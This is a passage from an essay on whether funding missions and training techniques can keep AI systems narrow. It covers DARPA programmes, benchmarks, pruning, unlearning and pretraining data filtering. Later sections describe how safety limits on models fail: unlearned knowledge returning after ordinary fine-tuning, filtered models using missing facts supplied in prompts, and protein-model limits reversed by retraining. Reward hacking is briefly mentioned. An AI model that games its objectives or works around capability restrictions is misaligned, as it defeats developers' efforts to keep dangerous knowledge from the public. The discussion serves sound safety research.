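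Howell and colleagues suggest in *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* (Microeconomic Insights) that open calls are best for modular technologies with low barriers to entry and a strong civilian industry. This describes a lot of AI software, though not the training of the largest models. If they are right, a government that writes detailed requirements for AI products may mostly support firms that are good at winning the next contract.

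Open calls, however, give up most of the control that a bounded mission is supposed to provide. The Air Force wanted firms to adapt products they were already developing for private customers. It attracted companies like Anduril, which won its first government contract through an open call in 2019 and now makes military drones. A funder who wants only bounded AI can't let companies propose whatever they like. The most workable compromise is probably to set firm limits on the problem and the system's abilities but let applicants choose the method.

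### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A well-designed funding call still has to attract researchers who are busy with other work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also sets aside money for calls on specific topics. Myers (2020) used these calls in *The Elasticity of Science* to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research.

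He measured the similarity between each call and each scientist's past publications with an algorithm that compares texts, giving more weight to rare terms. He then modelled who applied, using about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Larger sums attract more rivals, so the model also includes the number of competitors that a scientist would expect. If V is the value to the scientist of entering, p is the money on offer and s is the similarity to past work, the quantity he wanted is:

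ε = (∂V/∂p) / (∂V/∂s)

Scientists would give up only a small amount of similarity for a little more money. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity took a fourfold increase in funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), quoting an earlier version of the research, puts that increase at $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is not a big change. Myers gives the example of a virologist whose latest project was a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A more distant one, still within virology, would be a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that scientists respond to money, but much less than to how well a funding call matches their past work.

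NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio. Scientists may have neglected those subjects because they found them unattractive, so part of the premium may compensate them for that rather than for the move itself. Myers also found that more productive scientists seem to pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. In his most detailed comparison of journal impact, winning a targeted grant had practically the same benefit as winning an ordinary one, about 7%.

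The change may not last, however. According to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health, also based on an earlier version, many scientists went back to their main interests when the targeted grant ended. If AI researchers do the same, a five-year mission would draw them away from general-purpose AI only for those five years.

Paying an AI researcher to change topics could cost less or more than Myers's figure. It could cost less because AI researchers can take much of their code, hardware and mathematics to a new problem, while biologists often depend on equipment that costs over $100,000 an item and on years of experience with particular diseases. It could cost more because an AI researcher may have an offer from a company with far more money and computing power, while a biologist who turns down a targeted NIH call is often choosing an ordinary NIH grant instead. Moving from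 general-purpose models to grid controllers may also be a bigger change than moving from Zika to dengue.

### Milestones and exploration

Milestones let a funder end projects that are failing, but they can also discourage researchers from trying anything that might fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares life scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) gives its investigators long-term funding and lets them change direction. Standard NIH grants have shorter review cycles, outputs defined in advance and little tolerance of failure at renewal.

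According to Slate, the economists compared scientists who became HHMI investigators between 1993 and 1995 with winners of other prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. They gave more weight to winners of the other awards who resembled the HHMI investigators, and tracked how each group's output changed over time. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. The topics they studied also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of research.

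HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and no statistical adjustment can fully account for promise that only the selectors could see. The result still fits Azoulay's explanation to MIT News that researchers will only branch out if they believe nobody will punish them for failing in the short term.

*Funding Breakthrough Research*, which Azoulay also co-wrote, offers a way to reconcile this finding with the ARPA model. An ARPA programme director does the exploring, by choosing an unfamiliar problem and backing several risky approaches to it. Each team can then have strict milestones, because the director expects some teams to fail. This arrangement depends heavily on finding good directors.

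Whether a funder should fix the goal in advance also depends on whether anyone can define it clearly. Azoulay and Li discuss a machine learning contest from 2006, in which Netflix offered $1 million to any team that could improve its film recommendations by a set amount. Netflix supplied a large dataset and a single measure of error, and more than 2,000 teams entered. Goals this clear are rare in most sciences but common in AI, because developers need a score to train a system. Bounded missions are therefore easier to define in AI than in most fields.

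But some of the most valuable results come from research that nobody could have specified. A US government grant for work on "concrete computational complexity" led to RSA, an encryption method that made secure online commerce possible. A 1970s grant program for secure online shopping would probably have funded other people.

Strict milestones at a public agency would not stop the companies that build general-purpose AI. With less exploration, fewer researchers might stumble on dangerous new abilities, but that would help only if general-purpose AI depended on exploration by grant-funded scientists.

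### The start-ups that ARPA-E funded

ARPA-E gave its first grants in 2009 and 2010, so researchers have had time to track the recipients. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups from ARPA-E's 2010 awards with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age. Some of the others had applied to ARPA-E unsuccessfully, some had other government funding, and some had never applied.

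UMass Amherst reported that the ARPA-E start-ups patented at twice the rate of similar firms, while firms with other government funding had no such advantage. Goldstein and colleagues also found that the ARPA-E firms had more business success than rejected applicants, but they found no significant difference from other clean-energy start-ups. The measures of success were acquisitions, stock-market listings, survival through 2019 and venture capital raised through 2017, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*.

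The comparison with rejected applicants is more favourable to ARPA-E, but it may partly reflect the directors' choice of firms they already believed in. With only 25 funded firms, the study could also have missed a modest commercial benefit. Still, the doubling in patenting is large and suggests that an ARPA-style programme can increase invention in a chosen field. Goldstein warned in comments published by the University of Cambridge that there is no evidence the model would work as a general fund for science and technology.

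A bounded AI programme could have the same trouble with the market. It might produce a better specialised tool for reading scans, but hospitals might still buy a general-purpose assistant that does the job adequately along with many others. The developer would then have to make the tool more general or find a protected market for it. Public funding for the invention can't guarantee that the bounded version will sell.

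### Adding a direction and closing one

The Air Force and ARPA-E studies mainly show that funding can increase output, and the NIH and HHMI studies show that it can change the direction of research. None of them measures how much research stopped elsewhere as a result. The closest evidence is the drop in patenting among winners of the Air Force's most tightly specified competitions. Howell and colleagues suggest that a firm focused on its next award has less reason to protect inventions for other markets. The narrow contracts may have crowded out other work, but the missing patents could equally have been for work the Air Force wanted. The firms also had only about 20 employees on average.

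If a mission drew leading researchers away from general-purpose AI, other researchers would probably take their place. Myers cites research by Azoulay and others, which found that when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly, scientists from neighbouring fields move in, apparently because they face less competition and fewer gatekeepers. A mission could make similar room for newcomers, especially as companies would still have the money to hire them and the computers they need.

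Mission funding can even pay for the general AI work it was meant to replace. The Air Force's open awards brought in venture capital, which a company can spend on whatever its investors like. A start-up could use a government grant for a medical AI system to show that its technology works, use that result to raise private money, and then build something general.

A funder can stop supporting a line of research with its own budget. Between 2001 and 2008, DARPA's director Tony Tether moved the agency toward applied military projects with strict milestones. During this period, the share of its funding that went to academic researchers fell by half, while its total budget stayed the same. Other funders could still support those researchers. A government could also forbid its contractors to build general-purpose systems, but the ban would apply only to those contractors.

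A funder's ability to close off lines of research therefore depends on how much of the field it pays for, and in AI the public share is small. DARPA's $3 billion budget in 2018 covered all its work, from materials to medicine. Small-business research programmes at 11 US agencies, including the Air Force's, spent another $3.11 billion that year. Several technology companies now each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, largely for AI. If moving an AI researcher cost as much as moving one of Myers's biologists, DARPA's entire 2018 budget would pay for 3,000 researchers to shift their topic slightly.

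Small sums can still greatly influence a field's direction. ARPA-E's target of $100 per kilowatt-hour became the benchmark for the whole storage industry, including companies that never received ARPA-E funding. A well-chosen AI target might similarly lead companies to compete to build the most reliable grid controller or the best checker of mathematical proofs. But they could do so while continuing to work on general-purpose models.

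A mission would, on its own, reduce work on general-purpose AI only if it took scarce people or computing power faster than companies could replace them. A programme that large would look more like wartime mobilisation than like anything DARPA has run.

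## What happened when AI research was run by missions and metrics?

DARPA began funding AI research in the early 1960s and at first attached few conditions. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing programmes from 1962 to 1964, believed in funding people instead of projects. Leading groups at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT received grants of two to three million dollars a year. Many of these researchers wanted to build a machine that could think, but they disagreed about what thinking was and had no accepted way to test whose approach was better. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe programme managers who lacked the expertise to evaluate the work and judged it by how nervous a speaker looked and how the other grantees reacted.

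From 1971 on, DARPA also tried stating a goal and measuring the results. Four of these efforts are documented well enough to compare what the agency asked for with what it got.

### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–76

The first was a five-year programme to build machines that understand speech. A group that included the AI pioneer Allen Newell drew up its target. A system had to accept connected speech, with no pauses between words, from many speakers using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It had to get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time, using about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. This was very ambitious because hardly anyone had worked on connected speech before.

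The group also made the job easier by limiting speakers to a single task and a grammar designed for it. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which met the target by 1976, stored every sentence the grammar allowed in one large network of sounds, then searched for the path that best matched the recording. A sentence outside the grammar had no path, so Harpy couldn't recognise it.

DARPA still withdrew all support from speech recognition in 1976 because, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the field did not seem to be making enough progress. A system that required users to speak in an artificial grammar was probably still too far from anything an officer could use. The field also had a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had likened its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and Koch and Peterson think his criticism did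 much to keep funding away until the mid-1980s.

The research still had lasting effects, and one of the bounded mission's most useful products was a technique that worked in other domains. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system from the programme, used a "blackboard", a shared memory where separate parts of a program post their partial conclusions for the others to use. In the 1980s, blackboards became an important part of programs that had nothing to do with speech.

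### Strategic Computing, 1983–93

DARPA's next big AI programme instead used missions as a way to develop broader technology. The agency's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". Roland and Shiman put the total spending at just over $1 billion. The programme's founders imagined computers that would run ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a person.

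Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund a broad base of chips, computer designs and AI software, and then see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*, Kahn considered naming the products in advance close to a fool's errand, but Cooper was the one who sold the programme to Washington. The plan therefore included three applications, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists as robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy.

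Each application needed several kinds of AI. The pilot's associate, for example, was to combine five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. They would plan missions, monitor the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. The computer would also have to understand the pilot's speech over cockpit noise. Cooper expected the demands of these projects to drive advances in the underlying technology.

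Researchers exceeded the original targets for speech recognition, which included a vocabulary of 10,000 words, any speaker and moderate background noise. They also did better than planned at getting computers to understand written English. The plan had also called for a vision system that could carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1993, but DARPA had dropped that goal by 1987. Two companies tried and failed to build a generic expert system that developers could adapt to any subject, and the applications came to rely on software written for one domain at a time.

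The Navy got two usable expert systems for planning and analysis. DARPA cancelled the land vehicle and the pilot's associate, although some components of the pilot's associate were useful. Software for planning military transport, which DARPA added later, reportedly helped enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. By then DARPA had quietly changed the programme's goal from machine intelligence to high-performance computing.

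Roland and Shiman's account doesn't support the conclusion that practical missions keep researchers away from general AI. They think the programme went where the technology allowed, and that its managers could not coordinate components that nobody had yet invented. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book on Gwern's website, similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature. Poor management is another possible cause, since DARPA went through at least eight management schemes in ten years. The agency commissioned the historians' book and then withdrew its support, so they had no obvious reason to be kind to it.

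### Shared tasks with a single score

In 1985, while Strategic Computing was still under way, a DARPA programme manager named Allen Sears had a small budget for speech recognition and needed to show what the money was buying. He proposed a contest in which DARPA would choose the task and teams would run their systems on recordings they had never heard. The team whose system transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods to the others. This approach became known as the Common Task Framework, or "benchmarking".

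Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. It had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's system used hand-written rules. The other, from the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states, such as the sounds a speaker intends. The program estimates from many recordings how likely each state is to produce a given signal and to follow another state. Speech recognisers of this period also counted how often words occurred together. Roland and Shiman give the example of "right" and "write", which sound the same, but only "right" often follows "turn".

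The statistical system won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical system won easily. Counting correct words had settled in two years a dispute that researchers had failed to settle by argument. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists who cared about theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

Other fields copied the method. In 1993, Bell Labs released a set of handwritten digits, which became one of the most famous tests in machine learning. By then, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha had created an online repository where anyone could download datasets to compare algorithms. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember benchmarks taking over their field in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Before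 that, they had relied on DARPA's "patient money", which required no deliverables, and had presented their programs through toy demonstrations.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* observes that benchmarks succeeded even though they "shouldn't have worked", since statistics called for locking test data in a vault and machine learning researchers put it on the internet. Statisticians had reason to expect trouble, because researchers who keep testing on the same public data may end up with programs that do well only on that data.

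### The driverless-vehicle races

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004, this time with prizes. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, according to The Future of Things' *DARPA's Urban Challenge 2007*. DARPA told Congress that it had chosen to use its prize authority for autonomous ground vehicles after consulting military leaders and reviewing a National Academy of Engineering report on prizes. Teams could use any method, and the main test was whether a vehicle could complete the course without a driver, and how fast.

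| Race | Course | Teams | Finishers | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada | 15 finalists | 0 | $1 million, unclaimed |
| October 2005 | 132 miles in southern Nevada | 195 entered | 5 | $2 million |
| November 2007 | A former air base, in traffic | 89 applied, 11 reached the final | 6 | $2 million |

No vehicle finished the first race, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge* page. Eighteen months later, Stanford's vehicle Stanley won the second in 6 hours and 53 minutes (DARPA, 2014). The third race, the Urban Challenge, added merging, parking and intersections. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 officials judged it with copies of the California driver's handbook. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in just over four hours, by DARPA's account, and Stanford came second.

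DARPA paid $5.5 million in prizes over the three races and gave 11 teams up to $1 million each to prepare for the last race. The programme was cheap for the agency, but its full cost was higher because universities, sponsors and volunteers also contributed.

The military fell far short of Congress's goal for 2015, and the main effects were commercial. In 2009 Google started a self-driving project, now the robotaxi company Waymo, built around veterans of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. DARPA credits the fresh thinking of the first entrants with setting off major advances. Its races probably brought the right people together and persuaded investors that the problem was solvable. But Waymo didn't open fully driverless rides to the public until 2020, so it took more than a decade to get from completing a course on an air base to carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

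Supporters of bounded missions can point to the races as an encouraging example. DARPA asked for vehicles that could drive, and the winners could do little else. DARPA had cancelled its land vehicle in the 1980s, but the prizes were not the only reason the races turned out differently. The teams of 2005 had computers and sensors that nobody could have bought twenty years earlier, and they could build on earlier work, including Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicles, which had continued after Strategic Computing ended.

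### How narrow scores favoured general methods

When DARPA asked for narrow systems, researchers usually built them. The speech recogniser that won in 1988 could only transcribe speech. Koch and Peterson nevertheless argue that the shared tasks prepared the way for general-purpose AI by encouraging a particular kind of method.

The process began with a funder who looked only at accuracy. AI researchers had also cared about whether a program resembled human thought, rested on a sound theory or could explain its answers. None of this counted toward the score, so an inelegant method could win. The test data was also new to the systems, which had to cope with accents and phrases their makers had not anticipated. People who wrote rules had to add each exception by hand, while a program that learned from examples could improve with more examples and a faster computer.

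Suppose a rule-based system gets 80% of words right and gains one percentage point a year from its programmers' work. A learning system starts at 70% but gains four points a year, because recordings and computing keep getting cheaper. After four years, the learning system leads by 86% to 84%. A funder who gives the grant to the highest score will then switch to the learning system, even if everyone understands the rule-based one better.

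A method that learns from examples is also easier to apply in another field. Rules about English pronunciation are useless for recognising photographs, but a learning algorithm may need only modest changes and a new dataset. Because DARPA made teams share their methods, others could find out what had worked and try it on their own tasks.

The best-known result of this process came in 2012, in a contest to label the objects in photographs from a dataset called ImageNet. A neural network named AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was almost the same as that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had eight layers and 60 million adjustable parameters, up from three hidden layers and 10,000 parameters. Researchers learned that they could raise their scores by making networks and datasets bigger. The safest way to publish was then to make a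 slight improvement to the current winner.

AlexNet was still narrow, because it could only label pictures. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, companies were competing fiercely to build the best classifier of dog breeds. Systems became general later. In 2013 Google researchers showed that networks could learn a lot by predicting words in ordinary text, which needs no human labels and exists in enormous amounts. In 2017 another Google team introduced the Transformer, a network design that accounts for how all the words in a passage relate to one another. These two advances led to foundation models for language, which soon took the top scores on one benchmark after another, leaving less and less reason to build a separate system for each task.

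Scoring systems on narrow tasks therefore kept most of them narrow for about 25 years, but it also favoured methods that did not depend on a particular domain. This should worry supporters of bounded missions, because the winners of a dozen unrelated programmes could now all be using the same model.

If this account is right, a funder who wants narrow systems has to score something besides accuracy. Early machine learning papers often included "learning curves", which plotted accuracy against the number of training examples and so gave researchers a reason to build programs that needed less data. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots. Bringing back a penalty for data or computing might slow the growth of the largest models, but it would not necessarily keep systems narrow, since people learn from very little data and are about as general as any known system. Testing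 directly for unwanted abilities would fit the funder's purpose better.

### Computing power, data and money

Koch and Peterson's evidence is strongest on when AI research changed. They searched 90,000 papers, published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, for terms related to five approaches. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became far more common from 2013. The number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. This timing doesn't establish that benchmarks caused the change, because researchers had been using them throughout the period.

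Between the late 1980s and 2012, decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models were each popular for a time, and all did well under the same kind of scoring. If a single accuracy score were enough to make researchers abandon every method but one, they should have done so sooner. Koch and Peterson suggest that this took longer because reviewers still gave credit for theory and efficiency, and because no method could pull far ahead with the computers and data of the time.

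This makes computing power a serious rival explanation. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that most researchers considered deep networks computationally impractical until they could train them on graphics processors. Engineers had designed those chips for video games and film effects, so their development can't be credited to an AI mission. AlexNet also closely resembled LeNet, which suggests that inadequate hardware had held the idea back.

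Data is harder to separate from benchmarking, because ImageNet was both the benchmark and the source of AlexNet's training data. It had 1.3 million labelled pictures, far more than any earlier academic dataset of its kind, and AlexNet could not have learned so much without them. A contest held without enough data shows how much the data mattered. In 2017 social scientists challenged researchers to predict how children's lives would turn out, using a long-running study of vulnerable families. The machine learning models of the time did poorly, which Koch and Peterson attribute to sparse data.

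Commercial demand also mattered. Google and Facebook had huge stores of data, needed better software for search and advertising, and could afford to hire leading academics. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees improvement, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. A company that thinks this way would probably have favoured large models even without DARPA's contests.

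Koch and Peterson accept that all of these mattered. They claim that benchmarking gave deep learning an environment in which it could win. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper with the same argument, adds that the spread of deep learning also made benchmarks more important. Nobody can easily see how a large network reaches its answers, so researchers have less to judge it by other than its score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, also presents benchmarks as only part of why other approaches declined.

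They go further and say that general AI is getting closer because researchers focused on commercial tasks. But some developers, including OpenAI, were aiming for AGI from the start. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which convinced many people that one system could do many language tasks. The focus on narrow scores may explain why a suitable method was available, but it doesn't explain why companies spent so much on making that method general.

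### What would have happened otherwise?

We can't observe how AI would have developed without DARPA's contests, so the nearest comparison is between periods. Thirty years of open-ended grants did not produce general AI, and about thirty years of benchmarks came before systems that are fairly close to it. But computers were far more powerful in the second period, so the comparison is weak evidence about how to fund research. Koch and Peterson themselves call it "unanswerable" whether a field that concentrates on one approach builds knowledge better than one that explores freely.

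The same problem affects the other cases. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen wonders what might have happened if Strategic Computing had supported networking instead of AI, given that Tim Berners-Lee developed the early World Wide Web with almost no money. Carnegie Mellon might have built a good driverless car without a race. The choice of which cases to study is also biased. Historians write about the contest that led to AlexNet, while hundreds of benchmarks that led nowhere are mostly forgotten, which makes scores look more effective than they are.

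General-purpose systems probably would not have come much later without narrow scores, which matters for the question of risk. A small group around Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks when they were out of fashion, and the group would have gotten cheap graphics processors anyway. Public scores did make the results very hard to dismiss. My best guess is that general-purpose systems would have arrived some years later without them, but no experiment or comparison supports a particular number.

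### The mathematicians' complaint

Mathematics gives AI research a very clear measure of success, but mathematicians are now disputing its use. In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that one of them, Terence Tao, published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (2026). The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark.

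The medallists think the goal of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for it. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof for years, until it was ready for a textbook. The medallists say companies often rush to announce AI solutions without properly explaining the methods or crediting earlier work. They fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas, and that students will lose problems that would have taught them to do research.

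This differs from reward hacking because the proofs can be entirely correct. Solving a problem used to be a good measure of understanding because people could rarely solve one without understanding it. AI has weakened that link. Koch and Peterson describe a similar case in biology, where AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape very well but has brought scientists no closer to understanding how the protein folds.

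Many mathematicians agree with the medallists, and the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. But Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, publicly explained why he hadn't signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. For example, the accepted proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to work out what AI proofs mean, as they do with difficult human ones. That could preserve understanding if enough people want to do the work, but the medallists doubt that enough will.

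The declaration is about the loss of understanding and does not claim that AI systems that prove theorems are dangerous. But proving a famous conjecture is about as well defined as a research goal can be, and the systems now solving such problems are large language models, which can do much besides mathematics.

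## Can a strong system be trained to be narrow?

The most competent AI system in any one domain is now usually a general one, according to *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025). The models that are best at mathematics, for example, can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Developers who want a specialised model mostly fine-tune a general model instead of training a new one. This may only be for convenience, or it may be because some skills are too hard to learn without also learning others.

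### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and his colleagues at MIT tested this possibility with an artificial puzzle about parity, which is whether a string of bits (ones and zeros) contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each example has 64 random bits and four switches. Each switch is tied to four of the bits, and no two switches share any. When only one switch is on, the right answer is the parity of its four bits, and when all four are on, it is the parity of all 16. The network has to learn from examples which bits belong to which switch.

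Suppose the four groups contain three, two, one and two 1s. Their parities are odd, even, odd and even. The composite task covers all eight 1s, so its answer is even. A network that has already computed the four small parities can get this answer from them alone, because two odd groups add up to an even total.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four small tasks and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. Composite examples made up only a fifth of the mixture, so the networks trained on the composite task alone had far more practice at it.

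This happens because training moves a network's weights in whatever direction reduces the error, and with parity, hardly any small change to the weights helps. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 bits can still only guess the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four, so a network can find the small groups fairly easily. The small tasks then act as a curriculum for the composite task, which becomes the parity of four numbers the network can already compute.

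If this is right, a second hidden layer should help, because it lets the network calculate the small parities first and combine them afterwards. With only one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task, and they took much longer. But even these shallower networks learned faster from the mixture than from composite examples alone, so combining results in a later layer can't be the whole explanation.

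Michaud and colleagues stress that the puzzle is fairly contrived, and that in many domains developers can train good specialised models using only data from that domain. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need to learn from a large collection of text. The mixture also contained only the component skills of the composite task, so the experiment supports training on a task's prerequisites rather than on everything. But nobody has a list of the prerequisites for proving theorems or writing software, and training on everything is a way to cover them without knowing what they are.

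Irrelevant data may also be useful in itself. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large language models trained with enough computing power benefit even from text that developers would normally discard as poor, though such text does harm when computing power is more limited. If the finding holds for specialised models, restricting the training data to one subject reduces performance, and the loss grows as computing gets cheaper.

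### Cutting a general model down

If a skill requires broad training, a developer could train a general model first and narrow it afterwards. There are three common ways to do this. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that contribute least to the wanted task. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs on that task. Unlearning trains the existing network further to suppress particular skills or knowledge.

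Narrowing a network is hard because skills tend to be spread over many neurons (the small units that make up a network), and each neuron tends to serve many skills. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then pruned neurons to try to keep only one family. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted tasks, a little more training often brought back some of the ability they had meant to remove. How entangled the two families were depended on the random numbers each network started from.

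They had more success when they made the network tidy itself up before pruning. They trained it further on the wanted tasks alone, to minimise

E + λ(‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + … )

E is the error on the wanted tasks, ‖w₁‖ is the overall size of the weights going into and out of the first neuron, and λ sets how heavily size is penalized. Because of this penalty, training shrinks a neuron's weights toward zero unless the neuron helps enough with the wanted tasks. Michaud and colleagues could then delete more of the network, and it did not regain the unwanted tasks at any level of pruning.

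Next they compared methods on more natural problems. One was to recognise only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten numbers, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit recogniser took fewer examples than distilling it or training a new network. Only aggressive pruning could reliably produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, then trained the remaining network on Python to recover lost performance. For a given model size and amount of data, this worked much better than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The penalty on neurons, which had worked well on the parity puzzle, was less efficient here than simply pruning and retraining.

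In the Llama experiment, models that had lost neurons at random did about as well after the repair training as models that had lost the neurons ranked least important for Python. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to isolate the model's Python ability, because either the model has no separate set of Python neurons or the ranking failed to find them. Michaud and colleagues call the comparison tentative because they used a simple pruning method and did not tune their training settings for each model size.

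The Llama experiment also did not test what else the pruned models could do. It therefore shows a cheap way to make a *small* model that is good at Python, but does not show whether that model is narrow. The method also starts from an existing general model. A programme that got its specialised systems this way would depend on general-purpose AI, and the people running it would have good reason to want better general models.

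Unlearning has a poor record because it tends to suppress a model's outputs on a subject without removing the underlying knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that one of the best unlearning methods quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. Organisations that adopt a model routinely train it on their own documents, so they could remove such a limit unintentionally.

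### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

It is hard to extract knowledge from a model that never learned it, so O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering the training data. They targeted biology facts that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A program checked every document for suspicious terms, and in some versions a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it.

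The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of the unwanted knowledge. They did as well as the unfiltered model on questions from 53 other subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. Ordinary further training did not weaken the effect of filtering. The effect also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after training had withstood.

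This is impressive, but O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Their models were also weak by current standards, and could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. An assistant that can search the web could therefore find and use facts that were left out of its training data.

Later research has made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents, since a mostly harmless article may contain a sentence about the unwanted subject. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. A model trained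 on unfiltered data could have learned to predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering works better as models grow. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in models of up to five billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They suggest that a small model mostly learns the general structure of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger model also learns the details of each subject, which the filter removes. The trend is encouraging for limiting strong systems, but neither group tested models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

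Filtering can also narrow a system that is already specialised. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text, but left out viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones made 99% of the usual gain in predicting the effects of mutations on other proteins, but only 36% of the usual gain on viral ones. However, people with modest resources and the right data could reverse this limit. Maiwald and colleagues point out that biological models are usually small and freely available, which makes them easy to modify.

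Developers can make a subject harder for a model to relearn by actively suppressing it during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much further training as one that was only filtered to catch up with an unfiltered model. That further training still used only about a ten-thousandth as much text as the original training. Performance in biology fell somewhat more than under filtering alone, because biology and medicine overlap.

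### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces only one version of the model, but a hospital may legitimately need knowledge that the developer wants to keep from the public. It also depends on labelling billions of documents correctly. Several groups have tried to solve both problems by confining the sensitive knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can later remove.

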